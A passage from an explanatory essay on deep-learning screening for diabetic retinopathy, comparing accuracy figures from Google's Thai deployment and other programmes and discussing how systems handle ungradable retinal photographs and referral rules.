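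In their 2016 study, Gulshan and colleagues left 1,158 photographs, 11.6% of those eligible, out of the main EyePACS-1 test because they were not fully gradable. When they included these photographs in a second test and counted "ungradable" as a reason for referral, specificity at the high-sensitivity threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. Most of the extra false alarms were presumably photographs that ophthalmologists could read but the network classified as ungradable.

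People also disagree about which photographs are gradable. In a Kenyan study of about 600 photographs, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, three levels of graders judged 89.4%, 80.5% and 82.8% of them gradable. One person's quality label is therefore as open to question as one person's diagnosis. *Reproduction study using public data*, which tried to repeat the 2016 work, relied on a single grader without an ophthalmology licence to judge quality.

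During the Thai study, Google stopped automatically referring every patient whose photograph the classifier rejected as ungradable. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists instead began to review these photographs alongside the patients' medical records. This reduced unnecessary travel and required no new training data.

### Accuracy in the Thai screening programme

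Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured the system's accuracy at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). They analysed data from 7,651 patients and compared the system with regional retina specialists, who checked every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of specialists supplied adjudicated labels.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
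|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning system | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Regional retina specialists | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The system found more disease than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms. These figures are for vision-threatening retinopathy, defined as retinopathy graded "severe" or worse, or macular oedema, so they are not directly comparable with the 2016 results, which used a cut-off of "moderate".

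The study came out two years after the interviews with nurses, but Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance, which was probably this one. It therefore does not show that the problem with poor photographs had since been solved. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also excluded patients if nobody could photograph both of their eyes. Of the patients analysed, 31.5% were referred, but that figure combines referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it is unclear how many were due to ungradable images alone.

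*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the study, calls several of the system's benefits "implied but unproven". One is that software judges gradability more objectively than busy clinic staff. The commentary also points out that finding more disease helps patients only if they can get treatment.

### Screening programmes elsewhere

Poor photographs are a problem in the United States as well as in countries with few specialists. In a comparison of AI-based screening reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from American primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist eye clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. The Hospitalist, covering the same work at Temple University, reports that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training.

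Scotland uses a different rule for doubtful photographs. Its existing software, a support vector machine, separates screening visits with gradable photographs and no retinopathy from those that need manual grading. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* describes a neural network trained to make the same division. Poor photographs and diseased eyes both go to a human grader, so being rejected by the software does not by itself send a patient to another clinic.

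This rule works only if there are enough graders. England's programme produces over 12 million retinal images a year that need human grading, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026). Even if software could read 95% of them, people would still have to grade over 600,000 a year.

### Which problems better training data can fix

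Better training data can partly fix unreliable labels for borderline disease. Where graders overlooked a microaneurysm or mistook dust for a lesion, adjudication could recover the right answer from the photograph. More precise definitions can settle other disputes. But if a red dot could still be a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage after discussion, a more confident label would only hide the doubt. A quality check doesn't help either, because the photograph may be perfectly sharp. To handle such cases, the system must also refer photographs when its diagnosis is uncertain.

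A lack of poor photographs in the training data is easier to fix, up to a point. Developers could collect dim and blurred pictures from the clinics where the system will run, and label them using a sharper photograph of the same eye. The network could then learn to classify many pictures that it now rejects. But if blur has erased a diseased eye's only microaneurysm, the picture can look the same as one of a healthy eye and still have a different label. More data can't solve this problem, which also affected the cropped X marks on ballots. The remedy is a better photograph, which may require a darker room, a better camera or more practice for the person using it.

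Better training data might reduce the number of refusals, but it cannot fix a rule that burdens patients and nurses with each one. Someone still has to decide what happens to the remaining photographs. The original Thai rule required the patient to travel, whereas a voter usually doesn't have to do anything when election officials review a doubtful ballot mark.

A stricter threshold for refusal usually makes the system more accurate on the photographs it accepts, because it excludes more of the hard ones, but it leaves more work for staff. A developer can therefore improve a system's reported sensitivity and specificity by setting it to refuse more photographs. Clinics need to know how often the system refuses photographs taken by their own staff with their own cameras, and how many of those a specialist could have read.
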